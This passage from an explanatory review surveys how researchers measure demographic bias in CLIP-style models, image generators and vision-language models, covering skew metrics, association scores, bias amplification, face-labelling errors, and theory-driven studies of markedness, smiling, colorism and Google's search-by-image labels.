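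Proportional representation also requires a population that matches the prompt. For "scientist", Gupta and Brown used a broad category of American workers that is 48% female, but they note that women are about 20% of physicists and 75% of psychologists. Women appeared in 1 to 18% of the pictures of scientists, depending on the model. The highest figure is 30 points below women's share of the broad category but only about 2 points below their share of physicists. If "scientist" mainly refers to physicists in the training data, most of the 30-point gap reflects a mismatch between the prompt and the statistics.

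Equal performance concerns how well a model works for each group, not how often the group appears. A generator could draw only male surgeons by default and still meet this standard if it followed the prompt "a female surgeon" as well as "a male surgeon". The standard also applies to image-text models that answer in writing. In *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026) gave such models multiple-choice exam questions with a photograph of a face, which they presented as the user's own. They compared the models' accuracy for male and female users. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 100 (maximum bias), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.50 and the freely available Molmo-7B had the worst score, 3.44.

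### Skew in search results and labels

CLIP can also serve as a search engine. A user types a phrase, and the program ranks a collection of photographs by how similar their embeddings are to that of the phrase. Auditors then look at the first k results, because few people scroll further. A common measure is MaxSkew@k:

MaxSkew@k = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(group's share of the top k results / group's desired share)

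Here ln is the natural logarithm, so the skew is 0 when the two shares are equal, positive when the group appears too often and negative when it appears too rarely. Suppose the top ten results for a job show eight men and two women. If the desired split is even, the skew is ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47 for men and ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92 for women, so MaxSkew@10 is 0.47. If the desired share of women is 30%, as in the workforce, MaxSkew@10 falls to ln(0.8 / 0.7) = 0.13. Whoever sets the desired shares therefore chooses the fairness standard.

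MaxSkew measures only how overrepresented the most overrepresented group is, so it can understate the exclusion of another group. If five groups should each have 20% of the results, but one is missing and the other four have 25% each, MaxSkew is only ln(0.25 / 0.20) ≈ 0.22.

Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, use the name Max Skew for a different quantity. They take the difference between the rates at which a model gives two groups a label and divide it by the smaller rate. If a model labels 12% of Black men and 8% of white men as criminals, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5.

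Al Sahili and colleagues used this measure to separate the effects of a model's size and the amount and source of its training data. They compared OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenCLIP, a family of models that learn in the same way but from the public LAION collections, which let them change one factor at a time. They gave each model nearly 11,000 portraits from FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, and recorded how often it chose a crime-related label.

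| Training data | Gender skew, smaller model | Gender skew, larger model | Portraits given a crime label, smaller model | Portraits given a crime label, larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection, 400 million pairs | 1.19 | 0.23 | 8% | 13% |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.45 | 2.18 | 6% | 3% |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 1.07 | 2.65 | 5% | 3% |

A larger model had less gender skew when trained on OpenAI's data but more when trained on LAION's, so size doesn't have a fixed effect. Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that more LAION data makes bias worse, as it does in this table, but their other results are less consistent. On PATA, a set of photographs of people in scenes such as offices, the larger model's skew fell from 3.10 to 1.24 when the LAION collection grew.

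The source of the data made the clearest difference. For the larger model with 400 million pairs, changing from OpenAI's collection to LAION raised the gender skew from 0.23 to 2.18 on FairFace and from 0.20 to 3.10 on PATA. But for the smaller model, the same change lowered the skew on FairFace and raised it on PATA. Each combination also has only one trained model, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the same developers trained it again. Outsiders cannot examine OpenAI's unreleased collection to find out what in it makes the difference.

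A relative gap can be large even when hardly anyone receives the label. A model that labels 3% of men and 1% of women as criminals has a skew of 2, while one that labels 12% and 8% has a skew of 0.5, although its labels insult far more people. Al Sahili and colleagues therefore also report how often each label occurs. The larger model trained on OpenAI's data gave more than four times as many crime labels as the one trained on LAION, but distributed them more evenly between men and women.

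This second number matters most when someone tries to remove a bias. One technique, Bias Prompts, removes the directions in the text embeddings along which wordings for different groups, such as "male" and "female", differ. It cut the smaller CLIP model's gender skew for crime labels from 1.19 to 0.11. However, the share of portraits with a crime label rose from 8% to 28%, and the skew between races rose from 1.81 to 2.95, increases that an auditor who measured only the gender disparity would have missed.

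### Association scores

Counting labels shows only which category came first. An association score uses the similarities themselves, and so can detect a tendency that is too weak to change the top label. To find out whether CLIP associates a word with women or men, an auditor needs a set of photographs of each. The score is:

d = (word's average similarity to the women's photographs − its average similarity to the men's) / standard deviation of all these similarities

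Suppose the word "mechanic" has similarities of 0.20 and 0.22 with two photographs of women, and 0.26 and 0.28 with two of men. The averages are 0.21 for women and 0.27 for men, so the difference, women minus men, is −0.06. The standard deviation of the four numbers is about 0.032, so d is about −1.9, a strong association with men. Dividing by the standard deviation makes scores comparable between models whose similarities have different ranges. But d can be large even when the raw difference is tiny, so users may not notice any difference when d is large.

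Girrbach and colleagues used this score to test how much of a model's gender bias its training data can predict. They had already labelled the people in LAION-400M by perceived gender, using a classifier they trained on a sample of people whom three existing models had classified the same way. For each of 2,261 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they took the images that had the word in their caption and showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They then compared these shares with the association scores of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M.

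The association score was closely related to the share of women. A straight line predicting the score from that share accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation between words, depending on which photographs represented women and men. For two early versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from a larger but related collection, the comparison used the share of women in 100 generated pictures per word instead of the association score. The line then accounted for about 64% of the variation.

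These percentages mean that if one knows how male each word's pictures are, one can predict fairly well which words the model will treat as more male than others. They don't mean that about two thirds of the bias against female mechanics comes from pictures of mechanics. The remaining variation between words might come from indirect associations, such as a word often appearing beside another strongly gendered word, or from the training process. This is still much better evidence than a comparison with labour statistics, because it uses the data that the model or a closely related model learned from.

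The same analysis for race was inconclusive, because too few of the words appeared with people who weren't white. Girrbach and colleagues did find a racial pattern in the data itself. Among images whose captions contain a crime-related word, the share of people the classifier labeled Middle Eastern was 206% higher than in the whole collection, or about three times as high. For Black people it was 51% higher, and for white people 22% lower. A caption with such a word may describe a victim or a police officer as well as a suspect, so these figures don't measure how often people in each group are described as suspects.

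Associations inside a model matter more if they affect what users see. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in two CLIP models and BLIP-2, a similar system. One experiment used 1,000 portraits for each of six groups, such as Black women and Asian men. The researchers measured how much more strongly the model associated each portrait with the 25 most positive words in a list than with the 25 most negative. For each portrait, they then had the model retrieve the 500 closest sentences from about 20,000, each of the form "This is the word happy", and averaged people's pleasantness ratings for the words in them. The model retrieved more unpleasant words for portraits with more negative association scores. Across 114 analyses of this general kind, the average rank correlation was 0.83, where 1 would mean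 identical rankings.

Much of this is unsurprising, because the association scores and search results come from the same similarities. The variation between groups is more informative. In one experiment with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men, so association scores predict search results much better for some groups than for others. The evidence that the model treats groups differently comes from the average association scores, which were most negative for Black women and most positive for Asian women. The correlations can't show this, since each compares items within a single group. Ghate and colleagues accept that their design doesn't fully establish cause and effect.

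### Does a generator exaggerate its data?

Bias amplification occurs when a generator worsens an imbalance in its training images. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, found that women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training images but only 10% of those in the images it generated. They also showed why this comparison is misleading evidence of amplification.

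They measured amplification as the generated images' distance from an even split minus the training images' distance. For engineers, this is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 40 − 25 = 15 points. They repeated the calculation for 62 occupations, comparing 500 generated images for each of four prompts with 500 training images whose captions named the occupation. CLIP labelled the gender of the faces, and they kept only faces it labelled with at least 90% confidence. Amplification averaged 12.57 points.

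Training teaches a model to reproduce its data, so it is puzzling that a model would exaggerate the bias in them. Seshadri and colleagues read the captions and noticed that people tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the pictures of female mechanics had a caption that specified gender, but only 30% of those of male mechanics did. The prompts in a bias audit never specify gender. Among the training pictures of engineers, women made up 40% of those whose captions mentioned gender and 10% of those whose captions didn't. Women also made up 10% of the engineers the model generated, so it didn't exaggerate the bias in captions that, like the audit's prompts, leave gender out.

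Captions differ from prompts in other ways. A training caption containing "president" may refer to the head of a basketball team or a local business association, while the generator produces an image of a national leader when given "a photo of the face of a president". Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model to pick the 500 captions for each occupation whose wording was closest to the prompt. The table shows how much amplification remained under each comparison for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

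| Training images in the comparison | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts that don't mention gender | 4.35 |

About a third of the apparent amplification remained after both adjustments. Using training captions as prompts removed the mismatch altogether, and amplification was then minimal.

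This explanation does not reduce the disparity for a user who types "engineer" and gets nine men for every woman. If the model exaggerated the disparity in its data, developers would have reason to look for a fault in the training procedure. Seshadri and colleagues' results point instead to how people write captions. They leave out gender when it fits their expectations, so a short prompt resembles the captions of the most stereotypical pictures. Someone interpreting the images could have suspected this, but measuring how much of the gap it explains required a comparison of thousands of captions.

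Smith and colleagues cite the study's fall from 25% to 10% as their main example of amplification, but they don't mention the correction that the fall disappears when the captions match the prompt.

### Passing and failing

Most audits report how far a model is from some ideal but don't specify how far is acceptable. Smith and colleagues call this approach target fairness. They contrast it with threshold fairness, which adds a rule for deciding whether the model passes, ideally one that allows for chance.

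For example, a rule might require women's share of the images for a job to be within 5 points of their 30% share of the workforce, so between 25% and 35%. An auditor generates 100 images, and 20 show women. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100), or about 8 points, so the generator's true share could plausibly be between 12% and 28%. Part of that range is inside the permitted band, so the auditor can't yet conclude that the generator fails. With 1,000 images and the same share, the range narrows to between 17.5% and 22.5%, which is entirely below the band, so the generator fails. Under a similar rule for demographic parity, with a band from 45% to 55%, the first 100 images would have been enough to show that the generator fails.

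Smith and colleagues think exploratory audits and comparisons between models can do without such a rule. But a developer who announces that a generator is now fair should have stated in advance what would count as fair. Otherwise any reduction in the gap could be called a success, and readers can't compare one developer's claim with another's.

Critics also complain that researchers seldom defend their choice of target. In many audits, researchers measure the distance from an even split without explaining why images of every job should be half male and half female. The same objection applies to thresholds, because researchers have to justify choosing 5 points rather than 2 or 10. There is a separate dispute about whether thresholds suit questions of culture at all.

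The survey doesn't establish how common the problem is. Smith and colleagues say that most of the literature lacks decision rules, but they give no count, and they classify one study inconsistently. In that study, Ranjita Naik and Besmira Nushi found that only 8 of 43 occupations came within 5% of American workforce figures. Smith and colleagues list it as target fairness in one passage and threshold fairness in another, perhaps because a 5% band looks much the same whether researchers use it to describe their results or to judge them.

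### Reading groups from faces

Almost all of these numbers depend on software that assigns a gender or race to a face. For gender, the errors are usually too small to change the main result. For *Newer Is Not Fairer*, one of the two researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with DeepFace on 48. With such a small sample, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Even at that rate, if every error were a woman labelled as a man, the share of men in the paper's images would fall only from 76.4% to about 62%.

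Race is harder to label. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each group) of 0.767 for its own CLIP-based labels and 0.805 for a widely used classifier trained on FairFace. When Girrbach and colleagues had two people label the race of figures in 648 images, their agreement was 0.654 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, only slightly higher than the software's average agreement with them, 0.638. A better classifier can't fix this, because there is no clear right answer for it to learn. Small shares are especially doubtful, such as the 0.7% of Gupta and Brown's images that DeepFace labelled as Indian. Gupta and Brown checked only DeepFace's gender labels.

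Even testing a classifier is difficult with generated faces. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tries to obtain 1,832 faces with known labels by using prompts such as "a group of three Black women". The labels are correct only if the generator followed the prompts, which is one of the things a bias audit is meant to test.

Errors do the most damage when they are more frequent for one group than another. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) audited how faces change when the prompt names an emotion. The software used to rate attractiveness made errors on 23% of female faces and 9% of male faces, so a measured difference in attractiveness between men and women could come partly from those errors. The researchers argue that the errors alone can't explain how attractiveness changed with emotion, which is their main finding.

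Biased scoring software can also favor biased image generators. Developers often use CLIP to score how well a picture matches its prompt. Kuchlous et al. (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, found that CLIP gave lower scores to generators whose pictures were demographically balanced. A developer who chose a generator by this score alone would tend to choose a less balanced one.

In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to avoid labelling faces. They audited DALL-E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion, all since replaced by newer models. They generated 2,040 portraits from prompts that combined 17 descriptions of ethnicity with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" or "person", and used software to sort the portraits into 24 clusters of similar-looking images. They then generated pictures for 146 professions and recorded which cluster each picture was closest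 to. 40% of these pictures were closest to a single cluster, made up largely of portraits from prompts for white men or for people of unspecified gender and ethnicity.

Luccioni and colleagues also ranked the professions by the share of women among American workers. In the middle fifth of professions, where women were 47% of the workforce, 32% of Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 6% of DALL-E 2's fell into clusters associated with the word "woman". Although this method doesn't force each face into one of two categories, the clusters still depend on the category words in the first set of prompts, many of which came from the US census. To compare the pictures with labour statistics, the researchers also had to decide which clusters stood for women.

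*BiasIG* (2026), a set of tests for image generators, uses software that tries again when it can't classify a face and discards the image if it keeps failing. The audit therefore leaves out faces that don't fit its categories. If the software labels 60 of 100 pictures male and 20 female and discards the rest, the audit reports 75% men.

Refusals cause a similar problem. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), another set of tests, recommends reporting them next to the bias score. When a generator refuses a fifth or more of the prompts about race or religion, the paper recommends comparing it with others only on the prompts it answers. Among models that answer in writing, refusals have made some older tests nearly unusable. Hirota and colleagues tried four tests that ask about the person in a photograph, such as whether she is a chief executive or a secretary. Depending on the test, GPT-5 refused 49% to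 97% of the prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 81% to 100%.

They avoided this by asking for something unrelated to the photograph, such as a story about an imaginary person, and presenting the attached face as the user's own. None of the models refused. All 20 models tested gave characters different jobs depending on who seemed to be asking, with more mechanics for men and more nurses for women. On the scale from 0 to 100, the gender scores ranged from 14 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 48 for one of the freely available models. The method counts any such difference as bias. That is reasonable for a character's job, since a face reveals nothing about the user's interests, but the researchers again had to choose this standard before they could count anything.

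## Experiments whose measures come from a social theory

Some researchers use a social theory to choose what to measure. They start with a theory of how people tend to treat or portray different groups, work out what the same tendency would look like in a model's outputs, and test for it. This can reveal disparities they might not otherwise look for, but the model may not show the tendency the theory predicts.

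### Markedness

Linguists call a word marked if it has something added that sets it apart from a more basic word. "Lioness" is the marked form of "lion", which can also mean the whole species because it is unmarked. Later scholars applied the idea to social groups, arguing that people leave the dominant group unnamed and name the others, as when a newspaper writes "a female surgeon" for a woman but "a surgeon" for a man.

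Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, tested whether CLIP follows this pattern, leaving out race more often for White people than for others, and gender more often for men than for women. They used 86,744 photographs of faces from FairFace, which crowdworkers had sorted into seven racial or ethnic groups, two genders and nine age ranges. To test race, they compared each photograph with eight captions: "a photo of a person" and seven that named a group, such as "a photo of a Black person". A photograph counted as unmarked if the plain caption had the highest cosine similarity to it.

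Suppose a White man's photograph scores 0.25 with the plain caption, 0.24 with "a photo of a White person" and less with the other six captions. The photograph counts as unmarked. A Black woman's photograph scores 0.25 with the plain caption but 0.27 with "a photo of a Black person", so it counts as marked. The final figure for each group is the percentage of its photographs that are unmarked.

This was 47.9% for White people, below 17% for every other group, and below 1.5% for East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people. In the gender test, 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women were unmarked. Equal percentages, or a lower percentage for White people or for men, would have counted against the theory. Wolfe and Caliskan found one exception to the general pattern. From the age of 50, CLIP marked the gender of White men more often than that of Black women.

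CLIP left race unnamed more often for White faces than for other groups, but it still chose a racial label for just over half of the White faces. The percentages for race and gender are not comparable, because the plain caption was tested against seven alternatives for race and two for gender.

The figures also don't show that a search for "a person" would return mostly White people. In the example above, both photographs score 0.25 with the plain caption, so a search would rank them equally. Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) provide some evidence on this point. They blended photographs of Black men into photographs of White men in steps of 5%, and measured how similar each blend was to the labels "Black", "White" and "person". The score for "Black" changed with the mixture, while the scores for "White" and "person" were almost the same as each other and hardly changed. In CLIP, "White" therefore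 added almost nothing to "person", which fits the theory, but the Black faces were about as close to "person" as the White ones.

*Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) describes a simpler test with two captions per face, one naming the person's race and one not. CLIP usually chose the caption naming race for Black and Asian faces. For White faces, it chose the caption without "white" 51%, 54% and 33% of the time in three collections of photographs. How far White is the default therefore depends on the photographs.

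Wolfe and Caliskan also measured self-similarity, the average cosine similarity between all pairs of photographs in a group. They reasoned that if CLIP gives more weight to a group's race, it will place the group's photographs closer together. Among the racial groups, White people had the lowest score, 0.573, and Indian people the highest, 0.626. Women scored 0.592 and men 0.566. This is weaker evidence than the captions, because the photographs of White people may have varied more in pose, lighting or background.

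### Gender display

In the 1970s the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that advertisements show women in poses that signal deference. For example, a tilted head makes a person look ready to give way, and a smile can placate someone more powerful. If image generators have learned this convention, the women in their images should smile and tilt their heads more than the men.

*Smiling Women Pitching Down* (2023) reports an early test on 15,300 DALL-E 2 pictures covering 153 occupations. Women smiled and had their heads angled downwards more often than men, particularly in occupations where most workers are women. The difference was larger than in Google Images. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports a difference in smiling in later models too. In pictures of occupations from DALL-E 3 and Ideogram, 72.9% of the 192 women and 29.5% of the 410 men were smiling.

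*Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence* (Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel, 2026) tests hypotheses that the researchers registered before collecting 1,344 portraits from DALL-E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL. Some of the hypotheses came from the stereotype content model, a theory in social psychology according to which people judge groups mainly by warmth and competence, and stereotype women as warmer and men as more competent. The researchers predicted that the generators would draw more men than women for "a person", that adding "warm" would raise the share of women, and that adding "competent" would raise the share of men. The table shows the percentage of women in each set of 64 portraits.

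| Prompt | DALL-E 3 | Stable Diffusion XL | Midjourney |
|---|---|---|---|
| a person | 48.4 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| a warm person | 45.3 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| a competent person | 28.1 | 0 | 42.2 |

Only the third prediction held. For "a person", 141 of the 192 portraits showed women, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Adding "warm" made no significant difference. In two of the generators, the share of women was already so high that it could hardly have risen, but in DALL-E 3 it had ample room to rise and did not. Weinmann and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias may have produced the high share of women. That is possible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results and did not test it.

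For the poses, they asked for "a man" or "a woman" and planned to count how many of each smiled. The count was uninformative because every face from DALL-E 3 smiled, as did 97% of those from Stable Diffusion XL, but only two of Midjourney's 256. They switched to measuring how strongly a mouth curves. The software draws a triangle between the two corners of the mouth and the midpoint between the lips, and averages the angles at the corners. If the corners are 60 pixels apart and the midpoint is 8 pixels below the line between them, each angle is arctan(8/30), or about 15 degrees. Among the smiling faces from DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion XL, women averaged 16.6 degrees and men 14.0. This supports the theory, but less strongly than a difference in the planned count would have, because the researchers changed the measure after seeing the pictures.

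They also measured how far each head tilted sideways. The average was 7.7 degrees for women and 5.6 for men. The difference was clear in DALL-E 3, small in Stable Diffusion XL and not statistically significant in Midjourney, so Goffman's account fits some generators better than others. The researchers would have to ask viewers whether they see the women as deferential, because these measurements don't show that.

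### Perceived variability

Psychologists have long found that people see the members of other groups as more alike than the members of their own. Later studies of this perceived variability found that people in both dominant and subordinate groups also tend to see the subordinate group as more uniform. Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Cues of Gender and Race are Associated with Stereotyping*, tested whether models that write about pictures show the same tendency. They predicted that the models' stories about women would resemble one another more than stories about men, and stories about Black Americans more than stories about White Americans.

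The researchers used 40 photographs, ten each of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. All had neutral expressions and the same lighting and background, so differences between the photographs could not easily explain the result, unlike in the FairFace comparison. For each photograph, four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, each wrote 50 short stories about the person's typical day. The researchers converted the stories into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity between stories about different people in the same group. Because the result can depend on the embedding software, they used three programs and reported only patterns that appeared with at least two.

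All four models wrote more uniform stories about women than about men. The stories were also more alike for faces that people in a 415-person survey rated as more typical of their gender. Counting topics would have missed this, because none of the topics the researchers identified differed consistently between men and women.

The prediction failed for race. Three of the four models wrote more uniform stories about White Americans than about Black Americans, and the fourth showed no significant difference. Only one racial difference in topics appeared in all four models: stories about Black Americans mentioned basketball more often.

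One could defend the theory by arguing that developers have trained their models to take more care when writing about Black people, and Lee and colleagues suspect something similar. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after such training. It would also require more faces and prompts, since the study used only ten faces per group and one prompt. The researchers had tried more than 50 prompts and chose one that none of the models refused.

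### Colorism and family income

Colorism is unequal treatment by skin tone, both between racial groups and within them. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) cites a study that found that even among African American siblings, those with darker skin tended to have less education. Maurya and colleagues predicted that image generators would give lighter skin to people from richer families.

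The experiment used prompts for identity-card portraits of people in 210 occupations, such as an accountant "from a high income family" or "from a low income family". Each prompt had two versions, one of which also specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up. Three commercial generators, from Google, OpenAI and xAI, produced 2,515 usable portraits. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini then rated each face on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 for the lightest skin to 10 for the darkest. The prediction would have failed if the high-income group's average skin tone had been the same as the low-income group's, or darker.

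| Generator | Average tone, high income | Average tone, low income | Rated 1 to 5, high income | Rated 1 to 5, low income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 2.88 | 4.42 | 100% | 83.7% |
| GPT-5 Image Mini | 3.52 | 5.13 | 97.9% | 59.7% |
| Grok 2 Image | 4.26 | 5.06 | 91.4% | 65.0% |

All three generators depicted people from low-income families as darker than people from high-income families. Overall, 96.4% of the high-income portraits and 69.4% of the low-income ones fell in the lighter half of the scale. The size of the effect depends on the measure. Gemini's average shifted by about 1.5 steps and Grok's by 0.8, yet the share of faces in the lighter half fell further for Grok. This is because Gemini's high-income faces were so light that most of its low-income faces were still in the lighter half. GPT-5 Image Mini's difference of 1.6 steps is very large, at about 1.8 times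 the typical spread within an income group.

The gap was somewhat smaller when the prompt specified a plain background, a neutral expression and no make-up, but the reduction could have been due to chance. Maurya and colleagues also admit that they pooled the portraits instead of directly comparing the rich and poor versions of each occupation. But every occupation appeared equally often in both groups, so well-paid jobs cannot explain the difference. A direct comparison would mainly have made the margins of error more accurate.

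On real photographs with known skin-tone ratings, GPT-5 mini was wrong by an average of 0.93 steps, compared with 1.46 for 60 human volunteers. Averaging over hundreds of portraits would largely remove random mistakes of that size, but not systematic ones. If the generators lit poor people more dimly, or if GPT-5 mini rated people in shabby clothes as darker-skinned than they were, the measured gap would be larger than the real one. The researchers did not check the ratings on generated pictures.

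It is also unclear whether this is colorism or a stereotype about race. When the prompt mentioned a low income, the generators may have shown Black or South Asian people instead of White people, or they may have shown people from the same group with darker skin. Both fit the broad definition of colorism, but only the second distinguishes colorism from a racial stereotype. Prompting for "an Indian accountant" from a rich family and from a poor one would help to separate the two explanations.

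### Traits and decisions in VIGNETTE

In *VIGNETTE*, Raj, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied a more recent version of the stereotype content model to models that answer questions about pictures. They used an image generator to draw people from more than 150 social groups, such as "old", "Sikh" and "plumber", doing 75 activities, such as cooking and programming. They then joined the pictures in pairs to make more than 30 million images.

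The questions test four things:

- whether the model recognises what each person is doing
- what it assumes about them, such as who is struggling with the task
- which traits it attributes to two faces shown without any activity, such as who is dishonest
- whom it would choose for a role, such as a cook

Raj and colleagues score a group on a trait by taking how often a model picks the group for a favourable word and subtracting how often it picks the group for the opposite word. A group picked as friendly in 60% of its pairs and as unfriendly in 45% scores 15. If stereotypes were a simple ranking of groups, the groups with the worst trait scores would also be chosen less often for roles.

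In the three freely available models that Raj and colleagues tested, this often did not happen. The models attributed unfavourable traits to Black, Moroccan and Nepali people but frequently chose them for roles. They rated German and Greek people as capable but seldom chose them. Some answers, such as that Chinese people are bad at chess, matched no familiar stereotype. The researchers conclude that the models have complex and contradictory biases.

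The results count against a simple ranking of groups, but they barely test the stereotype content model. That theory allows mixed stereotypes, such as the view that old people are warm but not competent, so it can fit almost any pattern unless researchers state in advance which groups should score high on which traits. Some of the models' apparent preferences also come from the test format. Most questions offered only the two people as answers, so a model had to name one even when nothing in the picture favoured either. With so many groups and activities, some odd preferences are bound to appear.

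The image generator may also have added its own stereotypes. If it drew Sikh programmers in older offices than it drew French programmers in, a model might be responding to the office rather than the person. Two doctoral students checked whether 1,200 of the pictures showed the right person and activity, but they did not check whether the backgrounds were comparable.

### Confirming a prediction and confirming a mechanism

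As with the hundred engineers, a head count would have missed several of these disparities. The theories also made predictions that could fail, and some did. But a successful prediction does not prove that the cause the theory describes is at work inside the model.

Perceived variability is the clearest example. One explanation in psychology for why people see some groups as less varied is that powerful people have little need to notice differences among those with less power. This explanation doesn't apply to a language model, which has no position in a hierarchy. But if people have written more repetitive descriptions of women than of men, a model that copies those descriptions will produce more uniform stories about women.

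Copying could explain the other results as well. Photographs that illustrate articles about poverty may show darker-skinned people more often than photographs of wealthy families do, and a generator could learn the connection from the captions. Smiling has another explanation, because research cited by Weinmann and colleagues shows that women smile more than men especially when they know someone is watching, as they do when posing for a portrait. A generator trained on portraits would then draw more intense smiles on women whether or not a smile signals deference.

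The theories may still explain why people produced such captions and photographs, which is closer to their original purpose. Wolfe and Caliskan partly interpret their results this way, attributing them to the language and society that produced CLIP's training data. However, they could not examine the captions, which OpenAI had not released. Their experiment therefore shows that CLIP's choices fit the theory of markedness, but it remains a plausible hypothesis that the captions caused those choices.

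Looking inside a model has helped only a little so far. Raj and colleagues asked one of their models to choose people for roles with and without pictures. With pictures, it chose British and other European people more often, and Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Pakistani people less often. This suggests that some of the bias comes from the images, not only from the names of the groups. In one example, with a man and a woman both cooking, the model gave more weight to the man's face when asked whom to hire as a chef. This is consistent with a stereotype of chefs as men, but the researchers did not test whether changing the weight would change the answer.

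Another test with captions could help to explain markedness. Some linguists think that people leave a group unnamed because it is common, and others think it is because the group is dominant. White Americans are both, so CLIP's treatment of them can't show which explanation is right. Photographs of nurses could, because most nurses are women but men are the dominant group in society at large. An auditor could compare these photographs with the captions "a nurse", "a female nurse" and "a male nurse". CLIP should score "a nurse" highest more often for the women if being common matters more, and for the men if dominance does.

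## A sociological audit of Google's search by image

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used Pierre Bourdieu's sociology to interpret thousands of labels that Google gave to photographs of faces. They first looked for regularities in the labels, then used the theory to argue about where these came from and who is responsible for them, whereas the researchers who tested CLIP for markedness worked out their theory's predictions in advance. They released the study as a preprint in 2021, and *Social Science Computer Review* published a version in 2023.

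The study concerns search by image, then a feature of Google's search engine. A user uploaded a picture, and Google returned similar pictures, links to related web pages and a short label for what the picture showed. One label that prompted the study was "most black women in the world", which Google returned for a photograph of an African woman in traditional dress.

### Treating an algorithm as a subject

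The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu wanted to explain why social hierarchies last even when nobody openly enforces them. One of his main examples was school, where children from educated families arrive already speaking and behaving in ways that teachers reward. They get better marks, which make an inherited advantage look like talent. Bourdieu called this cultural reproduction.

A habitus is the set of dispositions that a person acquires from a social position and then acts on. For example, a surgeon's son may feel at ease in an interview at a hospital because he grew up among doctors. A field is an area of social life, such as medicine or art, with its own positions and idea of success. Bourdieu called habitus both structured and structuring, because people's surroundings form it and it then shapes what they do. If the surgeon's son later interviews applicants and prefers those who talk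 as he does, he helps preserve the hierarchy that favoured him.

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya couldn't study Google's staff, so they treated the algorithm as a subject, like a person with an upbringing. In this analogy, the training data, the engineers' decisions and the company take the place of family and school. The algorithm's habitus is the regular ways it labels people, and its field includes everyone who shaped it or uses it. The abstract of Papakyriakopoulos's 2021 talk in Princeton University's *CITP Seminar* describes the algorithm as a "window" on the attitudes of its designers and owners.

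The analogy is imperfect because a program, unlike the surgeon's son, has no position to gain or lose when it calls a man a businessperson. Computer scientists already accept that a trained system repeats patterns in its training data. Bourdieu's theory adds the idea that these patterns also reveal the culture of the people who built the system.

### The faces and their labels

Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya used 24,100 photographs from UTKFace, a public collection of faces from the internet with labels for age, gender and race. They uploaded each photograph twice, once in its original form, which could show the person's body and surroundings, and once cropped to the face. A program made these 48,200 uploads anonymously to limit personalisation. It used a German internet address so that the researchers could see whether location affected the results. Location seems to have had some effect, since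 one of the most common labels for Black people was "Frisur", the German word for hairstyle.

Google returned 17,944 different labels, such as "old lady on beach", "Italian actors over 50" and "happy african with laptop". About 14% included a celebrity's name, 7% a racial or ethnic group and 4% an age. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya also counted 44 labels about sexual orientation, which a photograph of a face cannot establish.

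The most common labels differed by gender and race. Google typically labelled women of all ages "girl", but was more likely to label men "man" or "gentleman". "Blond" was a common label for White women, and words about hair were common for Black people. Google often labelled Black men "player" and Asian and White men "businessperson", but none of the most common labels for women referred to a job.

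Most labels were in English, but about 10% of those for Asian faces were in Chinese, even though every upload came through Germany. Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya conclude that the algorithm treated language as part of a person's culture. A simpler explanation is that similar faces often appear on Chinese-language web pages, and Google took the labels from those pages.

The researchers also checked how often the gender in Google's labels agreed with the gender in UTKFace.

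| Racial category | Women whose label agreed | Men whose label agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 97% | 88% |
| Black | 97% | 93% |
| Indian | 98% | 92% |
| White | 98% | 98% |

Agreement was high for women in every group, and the errors were concentrated among men who were not White. Google gave a female label to 12% of the Asian men, compared with 2% of the White men. These results don't fit a simple hierarchy with men above women.

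Bias against Asian men is one possible reason, but age is another. Labels about babies and children were especially common for Asian, Indian and "other" faces, which Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya attribute to the ages of the people in UTKFace. A baby's sex is hard to tell from a photograph, so comparing only adults would be more informative.

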